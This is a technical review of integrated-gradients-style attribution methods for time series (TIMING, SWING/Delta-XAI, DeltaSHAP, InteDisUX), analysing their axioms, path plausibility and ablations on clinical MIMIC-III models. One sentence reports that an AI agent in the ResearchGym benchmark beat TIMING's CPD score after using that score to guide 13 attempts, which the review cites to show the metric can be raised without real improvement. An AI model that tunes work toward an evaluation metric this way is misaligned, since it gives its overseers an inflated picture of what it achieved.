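TIMING uses the same average but draws its masks differently. A generator $G$ picks $n$ segments with lengths between $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$, and these segments are what stays real:

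$$\mathrm{TIMING}_{t,d}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{M\sim G(n,\,s_{\min},\,s_{\max})}\big[\mathrm{MaskingIG}_{t,d}(x,M)\;\big|\;M_{t,d}=1\big]$$

For the product of two values, each value's score is $1 - q/2$, where $q$ is the probability that the second value moves when the first does. If every segment that includes one of the two time steps also includes the other, the values always move together. Then $q = 1$ and each value's score is 0.5, regardless of how much of the series the segments retain.

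### One mask for each point on the path

Taken literally, the formula requires a full IG calculation for every mask. With 50 masks and 50 interpolation points, that is 2,500 gradient calls. Jang and colleagues avoid this by drawing a new mask at each interpolation point:

1. Multiply the whole series by $\alpha$, starting at $\alpha = 0$.
2. Draw $n$ segments, each with a random length, a random variable and a random starting time, and put the real values back in those segments.
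3. Compute the gradient of the output at this series. Set it to zero for the retained values and add the rest to a running total.
4. Increase $\alpha$ by one step and repeat with new segments until $\alpha$ reaches 1.
5. Multiply each value's total by $x_{t,d}$ and divide by the number of points at which that value moved.

This works because TIMING averages over two things, the position $\alpha$ and the mask $M$, and the order of averaging does not matter:

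$$\mathbb{E}_M\left[\int_0^1 g(\alpha, M)\,d\alpha\right] = \int_0^1 \mathbb{E}_M\big[g(\alpha, M)\big]\,d\alpha$$

Here $g$ is the gradient with respect to the value in question, and $\mathbb{E}_M$ averages over the masks under which that value moves. The exchange is valid if the gradients are bounded, which the paper's proof assumes. The right-hand side needs the average over masks at each $\alpha$, and a single random mask gives an unbiased estimate of it. Errors at different points partly cancel in the sum. Expected gradients uses the same idea when it pairs each random $\alpha$ with a new baseline.

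Jang and colleagues describe the result as a highly fluctuating path from the baseline to the input. But it isn't the kind of path the completeness proof needs. Between one point and the next, a value may jump from 0.3 of its real size to its full size, or back, and the algorithm multiplies the gradient by $x_{t,d}$ instead of by that jump.

The shortcut makes the scores noisy. In the product example with independent masks, $p = 0.5$ and 50 points, the exact score is 0.75, and the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.06. Two runs on the same patient can therefore rank readings with similar scores differently. Running the method several times with different random seeds shows which differences in score are real, and averaging the runs reduces the noise.

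The printed pseudocode miscounts overlapping segments. It raises a value's counter once for every segment that covers the value, so a value inside three overlapping segments counts as retained three times at a single point. The last line then divides by the number of points minus this counter. With the paper's settings, a value in the middle of the series lies in 1.3 segments on average at each point, so over 50 points the counter reaches about 65 and the divisor is about −15. The correct divisor there is about 13, the number of points at which the value moved. Taken literally, the pseudocode would tend to reverse the signs of the scores from the 12th to the 37th hour of a 48-hour record, and would inflate scores wherever the divisor came close to zero.

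Another line in the pseudocode sets the gradient to zero for retained values, but it comes after the loop that draws the segments, so it affects only the last segment drawn.

The released code seems to have neither fault. In *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) say that it excludes the retained segments from both the scaling and the gradient, and divides each value's total by the number of times that value was allowed to vary. If their description is right, the overlap problem does not affect the published results, only implementations of TIMING that follow the printed algorithm.

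### How much of the series stays real

The default settings are 50 segments of 10 to 48 steps. Jang and colleagues chose them for their MIMIC-III series, which have 48 hourly steps and 32 variables, or 1,536 values. The average segment has 29 steps, so the 50 segments contain 1,450 values in total, but many of the segments overlap. If the lengths, variables and starting times are all uniformly random, about 59% of the series keeps its real values at each interpolation point.

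The share varies a lot over time. Few segments reach the ends of the series, so the first and last hours keep their real values only 16% of the time, compared with 73% in the middle. The share also varies between variables. Each segment covers a single variable, and about one in five gets no segment, so its whole history scales up from zero as in plain IG.

Because segments run along one variable, TIMING treats interactions over time differently from interactions between variables. Suppose a model multiplies two readings, both equal to 1, from the middle of the record:

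| The two readings | Chance that the second moves when the first does | Score of each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same variable, adjacent hours | 98% | 0.51 |
| Different variables, same hour | 26% | 0.87 |

The output changes by 1 in both cases. For adjacent hours, the scores add up to about 1, as in IG. For two variables, they add up to 1.74, so TIMING counts most of the interaction twice. If a model responds to high lactate only when blood pressure is low, those two readings will look more important than two consecutive lactate readings with an equally strong joint effect. A generator that retained the same hours for every variable would remove this difference, but Jang and colleagues do not test one.

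The defaults don't transfer to series of other sizes. In a series of 96 steps and one variable, the 50 segments would cover nearly the whole series. The first step would move in 47% of draws and the middle step in fewer than one in a trillion. Only the ends of the series would then get usable scores, while the middle would get zero or an undefined score from division by zero.

A reasonable way to adapt the settings is to keep the ratio

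$$\frac{n \times \text{average segment length}}{T \times D}$$

near its value for MIMIC-III, which is 0.94. For the series of 96 steps and one variable, with segments of the same length, this gives three segments instead of 50. It is also worth counting how often each value moved and discarding the scores of values that moved only a few times.

### Which axioms TIMING keeps

Jang and colleagues prove that TIMING satisfies sensitivity. Suppose the input and the baseline differ in a single value. If the mask lets that value change, the path starts at the baseline, because the other values are the same in both. MaskingIG therefore equals IG under every such mask, and so does its average over those masks. IG gives the value a non-zero score if the outputs differ, so TIMING does too.

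The proof is correct but covers a very narrow case. With a zero baseline, it applies only to series that are zero everywhere except at one point. In standardised hospital data, such a series would come from a patient with one abnormal reading and 1,535 exactly average ones. The property does not guarantee a non-zero score for a value that matters in an ordinary series.

For example, let $F = x_1(x_2 - 0.75)$ with input $(1,1)$ and a zero baseline. Setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output from 0.25 to 0, so the model uses $x_1$. When both values move, as in plain IG, $x_1$ gets $\int_0^1(\alpha - 0.75)\,d\alpha = -0.25$. When $x_2$ stays at its real value, $x_1$ gets $+0.25$. RandIG with $p = 0.5$ averages the two and gives $x_1$ a score of zero. Opposite effects in different contexts can cancel in any method that averages over contexts.

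Implementation invariance follows more directly. TIMING uses only the model's gradients and draws its masks independently of the model, so the argument for IG carries over, at least for the exact average over masks. In practice, sampling noise will make the scores of two equivalent models differ unless both are evaluated with the same random masks.

RandIG does not satisfy completeness. In the product example, its scores add up to $2 - p$, although the output changes by 1. The sum can also be too small. In the earlier review, "superb" and "excellent" each add 5 to the logit, and together they raise the probability of a positive review by 0.5. With $p = 0.5$, RandIG gives each word 0.13, so the scores add up to only 0.26.

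Jang and colleagues state that completeness isn't guaranteed and attribute this to the use of many baselines. But expected gradients also uses many baselines, and it keeps an exact total. The actual reason is the condition that the value moves. Let $\pi_{t,d}$ be the probability that value $(t,d)$ moves. Under each mask the scores of MaskingIG add up to $F(x) - F((1-M)\odot x)$, and averaging over all masks gives

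$$\sum_{t,d} \pi_{t,d}\,\mathrm{TIMING}_{t,d}(x) = F(x) - \mathbb{E}_M\big[F((1-M)\odot x)\big].$$

In the product example with $p = 0.5$, each score is 0.75, and the two scores weighted by 0.5 add up to 0.75. The masked series has an output of 1 only if both values are retained, which happens a quarter of the time, so the right-hand side is also $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$.

A user who needs scores that add up can multiply each TIMING score by the share of points at which that value moved. The scores then sum to the difference between the model's output for the real series and its average output for series with random gaps. However, this weighting biases the scores against the middle of the series. With the default settings, the first hour moves about three times as often as the middle hour, so the same effect would score about three times as high in the first hour. Dividing by the number of moves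 removes that bias and makes sense when the ranking matters more than the total.

*What Places an Action Boundary?* (Lan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) explains networks that find where actions start and end in a video, using a method that varies the context without losing completeness. The method starts from a series in which every time step is set to its dataset average, then restores the real steps in a random order until all are back. Each order is one unbroken path, so its scores add up to the full change in output, and scores averaged over several orders do too. In the product example, one order gives $(1,0)$ and the other $(0,1)$, and the average is $(0.5, 0.5)$.

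To save time, they let consecutive steps overlap. If $\kappa_t$ is the position of step $t$ in the order, scaled to run from 0 to 1, then at point $u$ on the path the step has covered the fraction

$$\beta_t(u) = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{u - (1-w)\kappa_t}{w},\,0,\,1\right)$$

of its way from the average to its real value, where clip limits the result to the range from 0 to 1. An overlap of $w = 1$ moves all the steps together, as in IG, and a small $w$ moves them almost one at a time. Each order takes a fixed number of gradient calls, whatever the length of the series. The cost is still a multiple of TIMING's, because the method needs several complete paths.

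### Are the masked series more plausible?

Jang and colleagues argue that retaining some values keeps each intermediate series closer to the real one. This is true in terms of distance, since with 59% of the values retained, an intermediate series is on average about a third closer to $x$ than the corresponding point on the IG path. But a series close to $x$ can still be impossible, as in the earlier example of a heartbeat with a single sample set to zero.

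Retaining segments keeps the overall amplitude closer to normal. In the earlier example of 100 independent noise values, halving the whole series put its squared length more than five standard deviations below the average. If 59 of the values stay real and the other 41 are halved, the squared length is about two standard deviations below average. If those 41 are set to zero instead, it is still only about three below. A model that responds to overall energy would therefore receive much less unusual inputs.

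Keeping segments intact introduces artificial jumps at their edges. Suppose both readings at a segment's edge are 1 in the earlier series, where consecutive readings have a correlation of 0.99. Halfway along the path, the last retained reading is 1 and the next is 0.5. Changes between consecutive readings have a standard deviation of about 0.14, so this jump is about 3.5 standard deviations, and at the start of the path it is about seven. Plain IG never creates such jumps, because it shrinks neighbouring readings together.

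RandIG creates far more places where a moving value meets a retained one than TIMING does. With $p = 0.5$, a variable with 48 steps has about 24 such places under RandIG, compared with at most about three on average under TIMING's default settings. This is the clearest argument for retaining segments rather than independently chosen points, and it holds for any series in which neighbouring values are similar.

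The effect of the remaining jumps depends on the model. Three jumps may barely change the output of a network that averages over the whole record, but may strongly change the output of one that detects sudden changes. Lan and colleagues raise this concern about predicted start and end times, which depend on where the content of a video changes. They found that attributions for these times varied more between random orders than attributions for the type of action did, which is consistent with artificial edges shifting the predicted boundaries. They therefore restore neighbouring time steps in groups, which confines most of the edges to the borders between groups.

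Keeping segments intact does not keep different variables consistent with each other. Suppose a patient's blood pressure is 120 over 80, in raw units with a baseline of zero. If the lower reading is retained while the upper one moves toward the baseline, the pressure halfway along the path is 60 over 80, which is impossible because the upper reading can't be below the lower one. Plain IG would give 60 over 40, which is dangerously low but does occur in real patients.

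In such cases, TIMING can depend more on behaviour outside the data than IG does. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ come from two sensors that always agree, and compare the models

$$f(x) = x_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad h(x) = x_2 + 10\,(x_2 - x_1)^2.$$

The models $f$ and $h$ agree on all real data. On the straight path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, the two sensors have equal values, so the squared term in $h$ and its gradient are zero, and IG gives $(0,1)$ for both models. RandIG with $p = 0.5$ also gives $(0,1)$ for $f$, but it gives $(-5,-4)$ for $h$, because half of its masks move one sensor while the other stays at 1. TIMING would behave similarly, since it draws its segments separately for each variable. The resulting scores for $h$ reflect its behavior during a sensor fault rather than on normal recordings.

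The paper doesn't measure how close the masked inputs are to the data, whether by density, distance to other real series or OOD score. It infers the improvement from a better result in a removal test. The checks described earlier for a path also work on masked series. The most useful statistic here is the largest change between consecutive readings, because it is the one segment edges distort.

### The ablation, the settings and the cost

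Jang and colleagues compare IG, RandIG and TIMING on a model that predicts death in MIMIC-III. Their metric, CPD, is the total change in the model's output as the 50 highest-ranked points are removed one by one. They replace the removed points with either zero or an average value.

| Method | CPD, replaced by zero | CPD, replaced by an average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IG | 0.342 | 0.172 |
| RandIG, $p = 0.7$ | 0.354 | 0.174 |
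| RandIG, $p = 0.5$ | 0.353 | 0.175 |
| RandIG, $p = 0.3$ | 0.350 | 0.175 |
| TIMING | 0.366 | 0.177 |

The standard errors are about 0.02 in the first column and 0.01 in the second, so TIMING's advantage over IG is only slightly more than one standard error with zeros and half of one with averages. The standard errors come from five repetitions of cross-validation, and some repetitions may produce models whose outputs change more for every method. If TIMING beat IG in all five, the evidence would be stronger than it looks from the standard errors, but the paper doesn't report the differences within each repetition.

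The advantage is also much smaller when the test replaces points with averages, at 0.005 compared with 0.024 when it replaces them with zero. IG, RandIG and TIMING all measure how the output changes as values rise from zero, so replacing points with zero tests them on the same change they compute. The second column is more relevant to a user who cares about departures from a typical value.

The paper also varies the number of segments and their lengths. These are the CPD scores with zeros as replacements:

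| Segment length in steps | 10 segments | 50 segments | 100 segments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 10 | 0.345 | 0.351 | 0.354 |
| 10 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.358 |
| 1 to 48 | 0.354 | 0.365 | 0.365 |
| 10 to 48 | 0.356 | 0.366 | 0.363 |

More segments and longer segments both retain more of the series, so the table mixes the effect of segment length with that of the retained share. To separate them, we can compare settings that retain about half of the values. RandIG with $p = 0.5$ retains 50% as scattered points and scores 0.353. A hundred segments of 10 steps retain about 46% and score 0.358, and 50 segments of 1 to 48 steps retain about 53% and score 0.365. Longer segments seem to help even when the retained share hardly changes, whereas RandIG does slightly worse as it retains more. Both patterns fit the view that avoiding jumps matters, but the differences are small compared with the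 standard errors, and the settings were compared on the same benchmark used for the main result.

However, a method can raise CPD without improving the path. In *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents on research tasks, an agent surpassed TIMING's CPD with a variant of IG that explains the margin between the predicted class and the next most likely class. The agent had used CPD to guide 13 attempts.

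TIMING takes about as long to run as IG, because both need one gradient call per interpolation point and drawing segments takes little time. Jang and colleagues report 0.04 seconds per patient on MIMIC-III. They do not state how many interpolation points they used, so the figure is hard to compare with other implementations. Unlike Guided IG, TIMING can process all the points in one batch.

### Adding up IG over segments

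Scores can also be assigned to whole segments without changing the path. *InteDisUX* (Tran, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines a segment's score as the sum of the IG scores of its time steps. The segment scores still add up to the full change in output. In the product example, a segment that contains both time steps gets 1, however IG divides the credit between them. Segment scores are therefore more reliable for closely linked readings, but they are still computed from all the implausible inputs on the straight path.

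The method also chooses the segments, starting from many short pieces of equal length. At each step, it considers every merger of two neighbours that lowers neither the average difference in shape between consecutive segments nor a faithfulness score. It picks the one that most increases the difference in shape, and stops when no merger qualifies. Merging needs no new gradients, because the two segments' scores add up. The faithfulness score is the drop in the model's confidence in the true class when the most important segment is reversed in time. Reversing a flat or symmetrical segment changes nothing, so this score misses a segment that matters only for its level.

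Tran and colleagues tested InteDisUX on 12 public datasets with five types of network. They compared it with three methods based on LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs for altered copies of the series. InteDisUX had the highest faithfulness on all 12. But InteDisUX uses that same score, including the true label, to decide which segments to merge, while the other methods do not. In a fairer comparison, the paper gave IG sums and LIME the same segments, chosen without the faithfulness score, and the IG sums were more faithful on 11 of the 12 datasets. Choosing segments by shape alone improved the score on only six datasets.

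## Using past windows as the path

A monitoring model makes a new prediction each time new readings arrive. For example, a hospital model might estimate every hour the risk that a patient will die within a day, using the latest 48 hours of readings. This fixed-length stretch of recent time steps is the model's window. Each hour the window moves forward one step, gaining the newest reading of every variable and losing the oldest.

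The model has therefore already received many real windows from the same patient. SWING (Shifted Window Integrated Gradients) uses these earlier windows as its baselines and as points on its path. Kim and colleagues introduced it in Delta-XAI, a framework for explaining why a prediction changed between times $T_1$ and $T_2$.

### Explaining a change

People who watch a monitor often care more about a change in risk than its level. Kim and colleagues give the example of a 75% sepsis risk, which is an improvement for a patient who was at 90% but a deterioration for one who was at 50%. An explanation of the 75% may highlight the readings that raised the first patient's risk, which doesn't help the doctor understand the improvement.

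*Why did the prediction change?* (Wang, 2024) describes similar questions from wind-turbine engineers, whose model predicts brake-pad failures. Wang's interface computes each feature's contribution at two dates and ranks the features by how much their contributions changed. For one turbine, the predicted probability of failure fell by 5.5 percentage points in 20 days, and the contributions of the three top-ranked features all changed sign.

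*Explaining an increase in predicted risk for clinical alerts* (Hardt, Rajkomar and colleagues, 2019) uses IG to explain why a patient's predicted risk has risen since the doctor's last visit. The baseline is the same patient with results that haven't changed since that visit. If the temperature was 99, 100.1, 100.2 and 100.9 °F at noon, 1, 2 and 3 pm, and the doctor came at 1:30, the baseline is 99, 100.1, 100.1 and 100.1 °F. Readings from before the visit are the same in both series, so they get zero attribution. Integrating helps when, for example, a temperature rises from 98 to 102 °F, because the risk may be flat around 102 °F but steep near the fever threshold of 100.4 °F, which the path crosses.

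The scores add up to the current prediction minus the prediction for this imagined patient. This difference only approximates the change in prediction since the visit, because the baseline keeps the times of all the later measurements, and a model may respond to the fact that someone ordered a test.

*DeltaSHAP* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison for a single step. It removes the newest readings, typically by repeating the previous ones, then restores them one at a time in random orders. Each reading's score is the average change in the prediction when it is restored. Older readings get no score, and the total leaves out the effect of time passing. Suppose a model multiplies the last two values, and its window moves from $(3,1)$ to $(1,2)$. The prediction falls from 3 to 2, but DeltaSHAP compares $(1,2)$ with $(1,1)$ and so explains a rise of 1.

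Effects can also be delayed. *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Predictions* (2021) introduced WinIT, which scores an observation by its effect on the predictions over the next several steps. Delta-XAI instead starts with the difference between two predictions and divides it among all the readings in either window.

### Turning a change into a single output

An attribution method explains one number, so Kim and colleagues wrap the model in a function that returns the change. Let $W$ be the window length and $x^{(T)}$ the window that ends at time $T$. The wrapper is

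$$g(x_{T_1-W+1},\dots,x_{T_2}) = F\big(x^{(T_2)}\big) - F\big(x^{(T_1)}\big).$$

Any method that can explain $F$ can then explain $g$, usually without modification. The gap $T_2 - T_1$ must be shorter than $W$ so that the two windows overlap.

By default, $F$ is the probability of the class that gained the most between the two times. In a two-class model, this is whichever class became more likely. A positive score therefore means that a reading favoured survival when a patient recovers, but death when the same patient gets worse an hour later. Fixing the class before plotting scores over time keeps the meaning of their sign consistent.

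IG with a zero baseline does not require running $g$, because the gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients. The scores for the change are therefore the scores for the later prediction minus those for the earlier one. For example, a model might multiply the two values in each two-step window of the series 0, 1, 1, 2. The window at time 3 is $(1,1)$ and the window at time 4 is $(1,2)$, so the prediction rises from 1 to 2.

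| | Time 2 | Time 3 | Time 4 | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value | 1 | 1 | 2 | |
| IG for the prediction at time 4 | outside | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| IG for the prediction at time 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | outside | 1 |
| Difference | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The value at time 2 has left the window, which removes its earlier contribution of 0.5. The value at time 3 is in both windows but contributes more to the second, because it now multiplies a 2. Kim and colleagues call this a delayed effect. The newest value contributes 1.

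Subtracting the two predictions' scores works for any method that is complete and linear, as long as both predictions use the same baseline window. Linearity means that the scores for the difference of two functions are the difference of their scores. Completeness means that the two sets of scores sum to $F(x^{(T_2)}) - F(x')$ and $F(x^{(T_1)}) - F(x')$, so the baseline's output cancels in the subtraction. A hospital can compute each hour's scores once and reuse them to explain the change between any two hours. GradSHAP draws its baselines at random, so it needs the same draws for both windows.

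Methods that learn a mask by optimisation are not linear. Kim and colleagues compared subtraction with the wrapper for one such method, Dynamask, on MIMIC-III. The CPD scores (the removal measure from the TIMING comparison), multiplied by 1,000, were 0.14 for subtraction and 11.72 for the wrapper.

The wrapper doesn't improve the path, since IG from a zero baseline still shrinks both windows towards zero.

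### The three parts of SWING

SWING replaces the zero baseline in three stages. Let $A^{b \to e}_t$ be the path attribution of the reading at time $t$ along a path from window $x^{(b)}$ to window $x^{(e)}$. It is zero for readings outside $x^{(e)}$. The formulas omit the variable index because every variable is treated the same way.

**The preceding window as baseline.** Kim and colleagues reason that the most realistic baseline for a window is the one just before it. Using it for both predictions and subtracting gives

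$$A^{T_2-1 \to T_2}_t - A^{T_1-1 \to T_1}_t.$$

The two baselines now differ, so their outputs no longer cancel. The scores add up to the last one-step change before $T_2$ minus the last one-step change before $T_1$. In the example, the predictions at times 2, 3 and 4 are 0, 1 and 2. Both changes are therefore 1, and the scores add up to 0 even though the prediction rose by 1.

**Averaging over both baselines.** To fix this, SWING explains both predictions from the window before $T_1$ and subtracts, does the same from the window before $T_2$, and averages the two results:

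$$\mathrm{SWING}_t = \frac12 \sum_{b \,\in\, \{T_1-1,\; T_2-1\}} \Big( A^{b \to T_2}_t - A^{b \to T_1}_t \Big)$$

**A path through every window in between.** Some of these paths now span many hours, and a straight line from a window at 8 am to one at 8 am the next day could pass through implausible blends. SWING instead visits every window on the way. A path from $b$ to $e$ has $m = |e-b|$ straight pieces. At progress $\alpha$, let $k$ be the whole part of $\alpha m$ and $r$ the remainder. With $\sigma = 1$ for a path forwards in time and $-1$ for one backwards, the intermediate input is

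$$\gamma(\alpha) = (1-r)\, x^{(b+\sigma k)} + r\, x^{(b+\sigma (k+1))}.$$

At $\alpha = 1$, the formula refers to a window one step beyond the end of the path. That window has zero weight, but it doesn't exist yet at the latest prediction, so the code should handle the endpoint separately. It is also best to use the same whole number of points on every piece. Kim and colleagues spread 50 steps evenly over each path, which on a path of seven pieces skips most of the corners where one piece meets the next.

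### Completeness and skew-symmetry

The completeness proof takes one baseline at a time. For a fixed $b$, each path is unbroken, so its attributions add up to the difference between the outputs at its ends:

$$\sum_t \Big(A^{b \to T_2}_t - A^{b \to T_1}_t\Big) = \Big[F(x^{(T_2)}) - F(x^{(b)})\Big] - \Big[F(x^{(T_1)}) - F(x^{(b)})\Big] = F(x^{(T_2)}) - F(x^{(T_1)}).$$

Both baselines give the full prediction change, so their average does too. (The printed proof uses the window before $T_1$ as the baseline in all four of its sums, where two of them should have the window before $T_2$. The result is the same.)

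Completeness only requires the two predictions to share a baseline, so either baseline alone would give the right total, although Kim and colleagues credit the averaging with ensuring it. Averaging also treats $T_1$ and $T_2$ symmetrically, which leads to a second property, skew-symmetry. If we explain the change from $T_2$ back to $T_1$ instead, every score keeps its size and reverses its sign, because exchanging $T_1$ and $T_2$ in the formula leaves the pair of baselines unchanged and reverses the subtraction.

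Reversing the path flips the sign of the scores only if both explanations use the same class. The default rule picks the class whose probability rises along the path, so in a two-class model, reversing the path also switches the class being explained. The two probabilities sum to one, so their gradients have opposite signs. This second sign change cancels the first, and the scores are the same in both directions.

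SWING also keeps implementation invariance, because it uses only the gradients of $F$ and takes its path from the recordings. Kim and colleagues don't claim that it satisfies sensitivity, which a path through real recordings doesn't guarantee.

### The example, path by path

In the series 0, 1, 1, 2, the windows at times 2, 3 and 4 are $(0,1)$, $(1,1)$ and $(1,2)$. All of SWING's paths consist of two moves:

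- From $(0,1)$ to $(1,1)$, the first position rises by 1 while the second stays at 1. The first position gets 1.
- From $(1,1)$ to $(1,2)$, the second position rises by 1 while the first stays at 1. The second position gets 1.

The time step at a given position depends on which window ends the path. For example, the first position is time 3 in the later window and time 2 in the earlier one.

| Path | Weight | Time 2 | Time 3 | Time 4 |
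| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From window 2 to window 4 | +½ | | 1 | 1 |
| From window 2 to window 3 | −½ | 1 | 0 | |
| From window 3 to window 4 | +½ | | 0 | 1 |
| From window 3 to itself | −½ | 0 | 0 | |
| SWING | | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The scores of −0.5, 0.5 and 1 add up to the rise of 1. The third part of SWING affects the first row, where a straight line from $(0,1)$ to $(1,2)$ would give 1.5 and 0.5. The final scores would then be −0.5, 0.75 and 0.75.

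Subtracting ordinary IG scores gave the same three numbers by coincidence. If the last value is 3 instead of 2, SWING gives −0.5, 0.5 and 2, while subtraction gives −0.5, 1 and 1.5.

For neighbouring predictions, where $T_2 = T_1 + 1$, the whole formula simplifies to

$$\mathrm{SWING}_t = A^{T_1 \to T_2}_t + \frac12\Big(A^{T_1-1 \to T_1}_{t-1} - A^{T_1-1 \to T_1}_{t}\Big).$$

The first term is IG from the earlier window to the later one, and it accounts for the whole change. The bracketed term comes from the previous change, between $T_1-1$ and $T_1$. It sums to zero over the series but shifts attribution between readings. In the example, the first term is $(0, 0, 1)$, and the −0.5 and 0.5 come from the bracketed term.

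As a result, SWING's scores depend on the first value of the series, which lies outside both windows and so affects neither prediction. If that value is 1 instead of 0, the scores become 0, 0 and 1. If it is 5, they become 2, −2 and 1. IG scores always depend on the baseline, but here the baseline depends on an old reading, so a sensor error just before the window could change the explanation of a prediction it didn't affect.

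### Are the blended windows plausible?

The corners of the path are real windows, which is a clear advantage over a path from zero. Between corners, each value is a weighted average of two consecutive readings, $(1-r)\,x_{t-1} + r\,x_t$. Halfway along a segment, the input is the recording smoothed by a two-point moving average.

Blending does little harm to a slowly changing series. In the earlier example, where consecutive readings have a correlation of 0.99, the blend keeps 99.5% of the variance. It is a little too smooth, since readings typically change by 0.10 instead of 0.14, but it has a normal level and no artificial jumps. A wave with a 48-step cycle loses only 0.2% of its amplitude.

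Blending windows distorts fast changes more. In the earlier series of 100 independent noise values, the halfway blend has an average squared length of 50, about 3.5 standard deviations below the average for a real series. This is still closer to a real series than the halfway point of ordinary IG. A single abnormal hourly reading becomes two half-sized ones, and a model that detects sharp spikes may miss both, so its output could fall and then recover along the path between two windows that both contain the spike.

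Categories can't be blended sensibly. In the MIMIC-III model that Kim and colleagues explain, 28 of the 42 listed inputs each represent a level of the Glasgow Coma Scale, which rates a patient's consciousness. When a patient's level changes, the input halfway along the path is half the old level and half the new one. But when a reading repeats the previous one, as it does when a hospital fills gaps with the last known value, the blend equals the real value.

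With a gap of 24 hours, the longest path has 25 pieces, so about half of its points are real windows if it is sampled in 50 evenly spaced steps. With a gap of one hour, it has two pieces, and nearly all its points are blends of neighbouring windows. Kim and colleagues say that the path stays near the data, which seems right for slow signals, but they don't measure its distance from real series. Using real windows also doesn't determine how to divide credit between two sensors whose readings always match.

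### Values that stay high

SWING gives zero attribution to a variable that has the same value in every window on the path. Suppose a model multiplies the newest lactate reading by an indicator of low blood pressure. Lactate has been at 4 for days, and the indicator rises from 0 to 1, so the output rises from 0 to 4. SWING attributes all 4 to blood pressure. Computing IG with a zero baseline before and after the rise, then subtracting the earlier scores from the later ones, attributes 2 to each variable.

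Lactate's zero attribution is reasonable if a nurse who knows the patient asks what happened in the last hour, because the lactate didn't change. It would mislead a doctor who asks why the patient is in danger or what to treat, because the fall in pressure would have had no effect without the high lactate. The doctor needs IG on the current prediction, with a typical patient as the baseline.

In a less obvious case, the model responds to how long a value has been high. Suppose it counts hours of fever in a four-hour window, and the series is 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, where 1 means fever. At time 5, the window is $(0,0,1,1)$ and the count is 2. At time 6, the window is $(0,1,1,1)$ and the count is 3.

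| | Time 4 | Time 5 | Time 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subtracting IG scores, zero baseline | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| SWING | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The count rose because the patient was still feverish at time 6. Without fever at that hour, the count would have stayed at 2. But SWING gives the newest reading an attribution of zero, because the last position also held a 1 in the earlier windows. It instead credits the first two feverish hours, because their positions held a 0 before. These two readings contribute equally to both predictions, so changing either one would not change the difference between the predictions.

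The model here is linear, so implausible inputs can't be the cause. SWING compares the current and earlier values at each position in the window, whereas the wrapper $g$ matches each reading across the two windows. SWING's result could still help someone find out when the fever began, but it is wrong for finding out which reading raised the count.

### The ablation at a gap of 24 hours

Kim and colleagues tested the parts of SWING on the MIMIC-III model, a recurrent network that predicts death within 24 hours. They explained changes over 24 hours and replaced each of 50 removed points with the variable's previous value (forward fill). Besides CPD, they report cumulative prediction preservation (CPP), which is the same total for the 50 lowest-ranked points. Lower CPP is better.

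| Version | CPD (higher is better) | CPP (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full SWING | 41.07 | 60.29 |
| Without averaging over both baselines | 55.01 | 71.01 |
| Without the past-window baseline | 40.55 | 80.62 |
| Without the past-window baseline or the path through windows | 45.82 | 104.05 |

All the standard errors are below 0.5. The values are multiplied by 1,000, so a CPD of 41.07 means the predicted probability moved by a total of 0.041.

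Dropping the average over both baselines improves CPD from 41.07 to 55.01 but worsens CPP from 60.29 to 71.01. Averaging therefore lowers CPD by a quarter, a larger loss than Kim and colleagues suggest when they conclude that it mainly helps preservation. The difference in CPD shrinks to 53.09 against 50.58 when they first average each reading's scores over neighbouring windows.

The first stage of SWING has the higher CPD, but its scores don't add up to the prediction change. Over a 24-hour gap, they add up to the change in the last hour before $T_2$ minus the change in the last hour before $T_1$. CPD uses only the ranking of the scores, so it doesn't measure whether they add up to the right quantity. A user who needs shares of the 24-hour change should keep the averaging, whatever the CPD.

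The last row is close to plain IG, which scored 45.75 and 103.48 at the same gap. Compared with plain IG, the full method reduces CPP by about 42% but also has a lower CPD, so its advantage at this gap is in identifying readings that matter little. Forward fill also suits SWING on CPP, because SWING tends to give low scores to unchanged readings, and replacing an unchanged reading with the one before it alters nothing.

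Kim and colleagues write that removing either the past-window baseline or the path through intermediate windows reduces performance, but no row of the table removes only the path. The table therefore can't show how much the path contributes when the past-window baseline is used. Without that baseline, adding the path improves CPP from 104.05 to 80.62 and lowers CPD from 45.82 to 40.55. In the version without averaging, each path covers a single hour and has no intermediate windows.

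#### How far back the baseline lies

SWING's baselines end one step before $T_1$ and $T_2$. Kim and colleagues also tried other distances at the same 24-hour gap:

| Steps back | CPD | CPP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 33.80 | 82.28 |
| 1 | 41.07 | 60.29 |
| 3 | 42.00 | 68.53 |
| 5 | 41.98 | 72.31 |
| 10 | 41.02 | 76.55 |

As the baselines move from one step back to ten, CPD hardly changes and CPP gets steadily worse. Moving them further back brings in more of the changes from before $T_1$. These changes cancel in the total but still shift credit between readings, as the bracketed term does in the formula for neighbouring predictions.

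The poor result at zero steps is surprising because that version uses only the windows from $T_1$ to $T_2$, so it contains exactly the change in question. The way it assigns credit may explain this. At zero steps, half the credit for each piece of the path goes to readings in the later window and half to readings in the earlier one. At one step back, the credit for the last hour goes entirely to the later window, where the newest readings are. Kim and colleagues don't test this explanation.

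### Running time and memory

On the MIMIC-III model, SWING took 0.35 seconds per explanation and IG took 0.08. Both peaked at 448 MB of graphics memory. Kim and colleagues list 24 GB TITAN RTX cards as their hardware. They write in the main text that SWING adds no computational overhead, but in the limitations section they say it adds some, which matches the timings. SWING is fast enough for hourly predictions, but it would be too slow to explain every update of a model that reads a heart recording hundreds of times a second. Results were stable between 10 and 100 points per path.

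Much of this work is redundant, because the published algorithm integrates along all four paths separately even though they consist of the same moves between neighbouring windows. For neighbouring predictions, the four paths contain four moves in total, but only two distinct ones. At a gap of 24 hours, they contain 50 moves, 25 of them distinct. A program can compute the scores for each distinct move once, by position, and then assign them to the right time steps.

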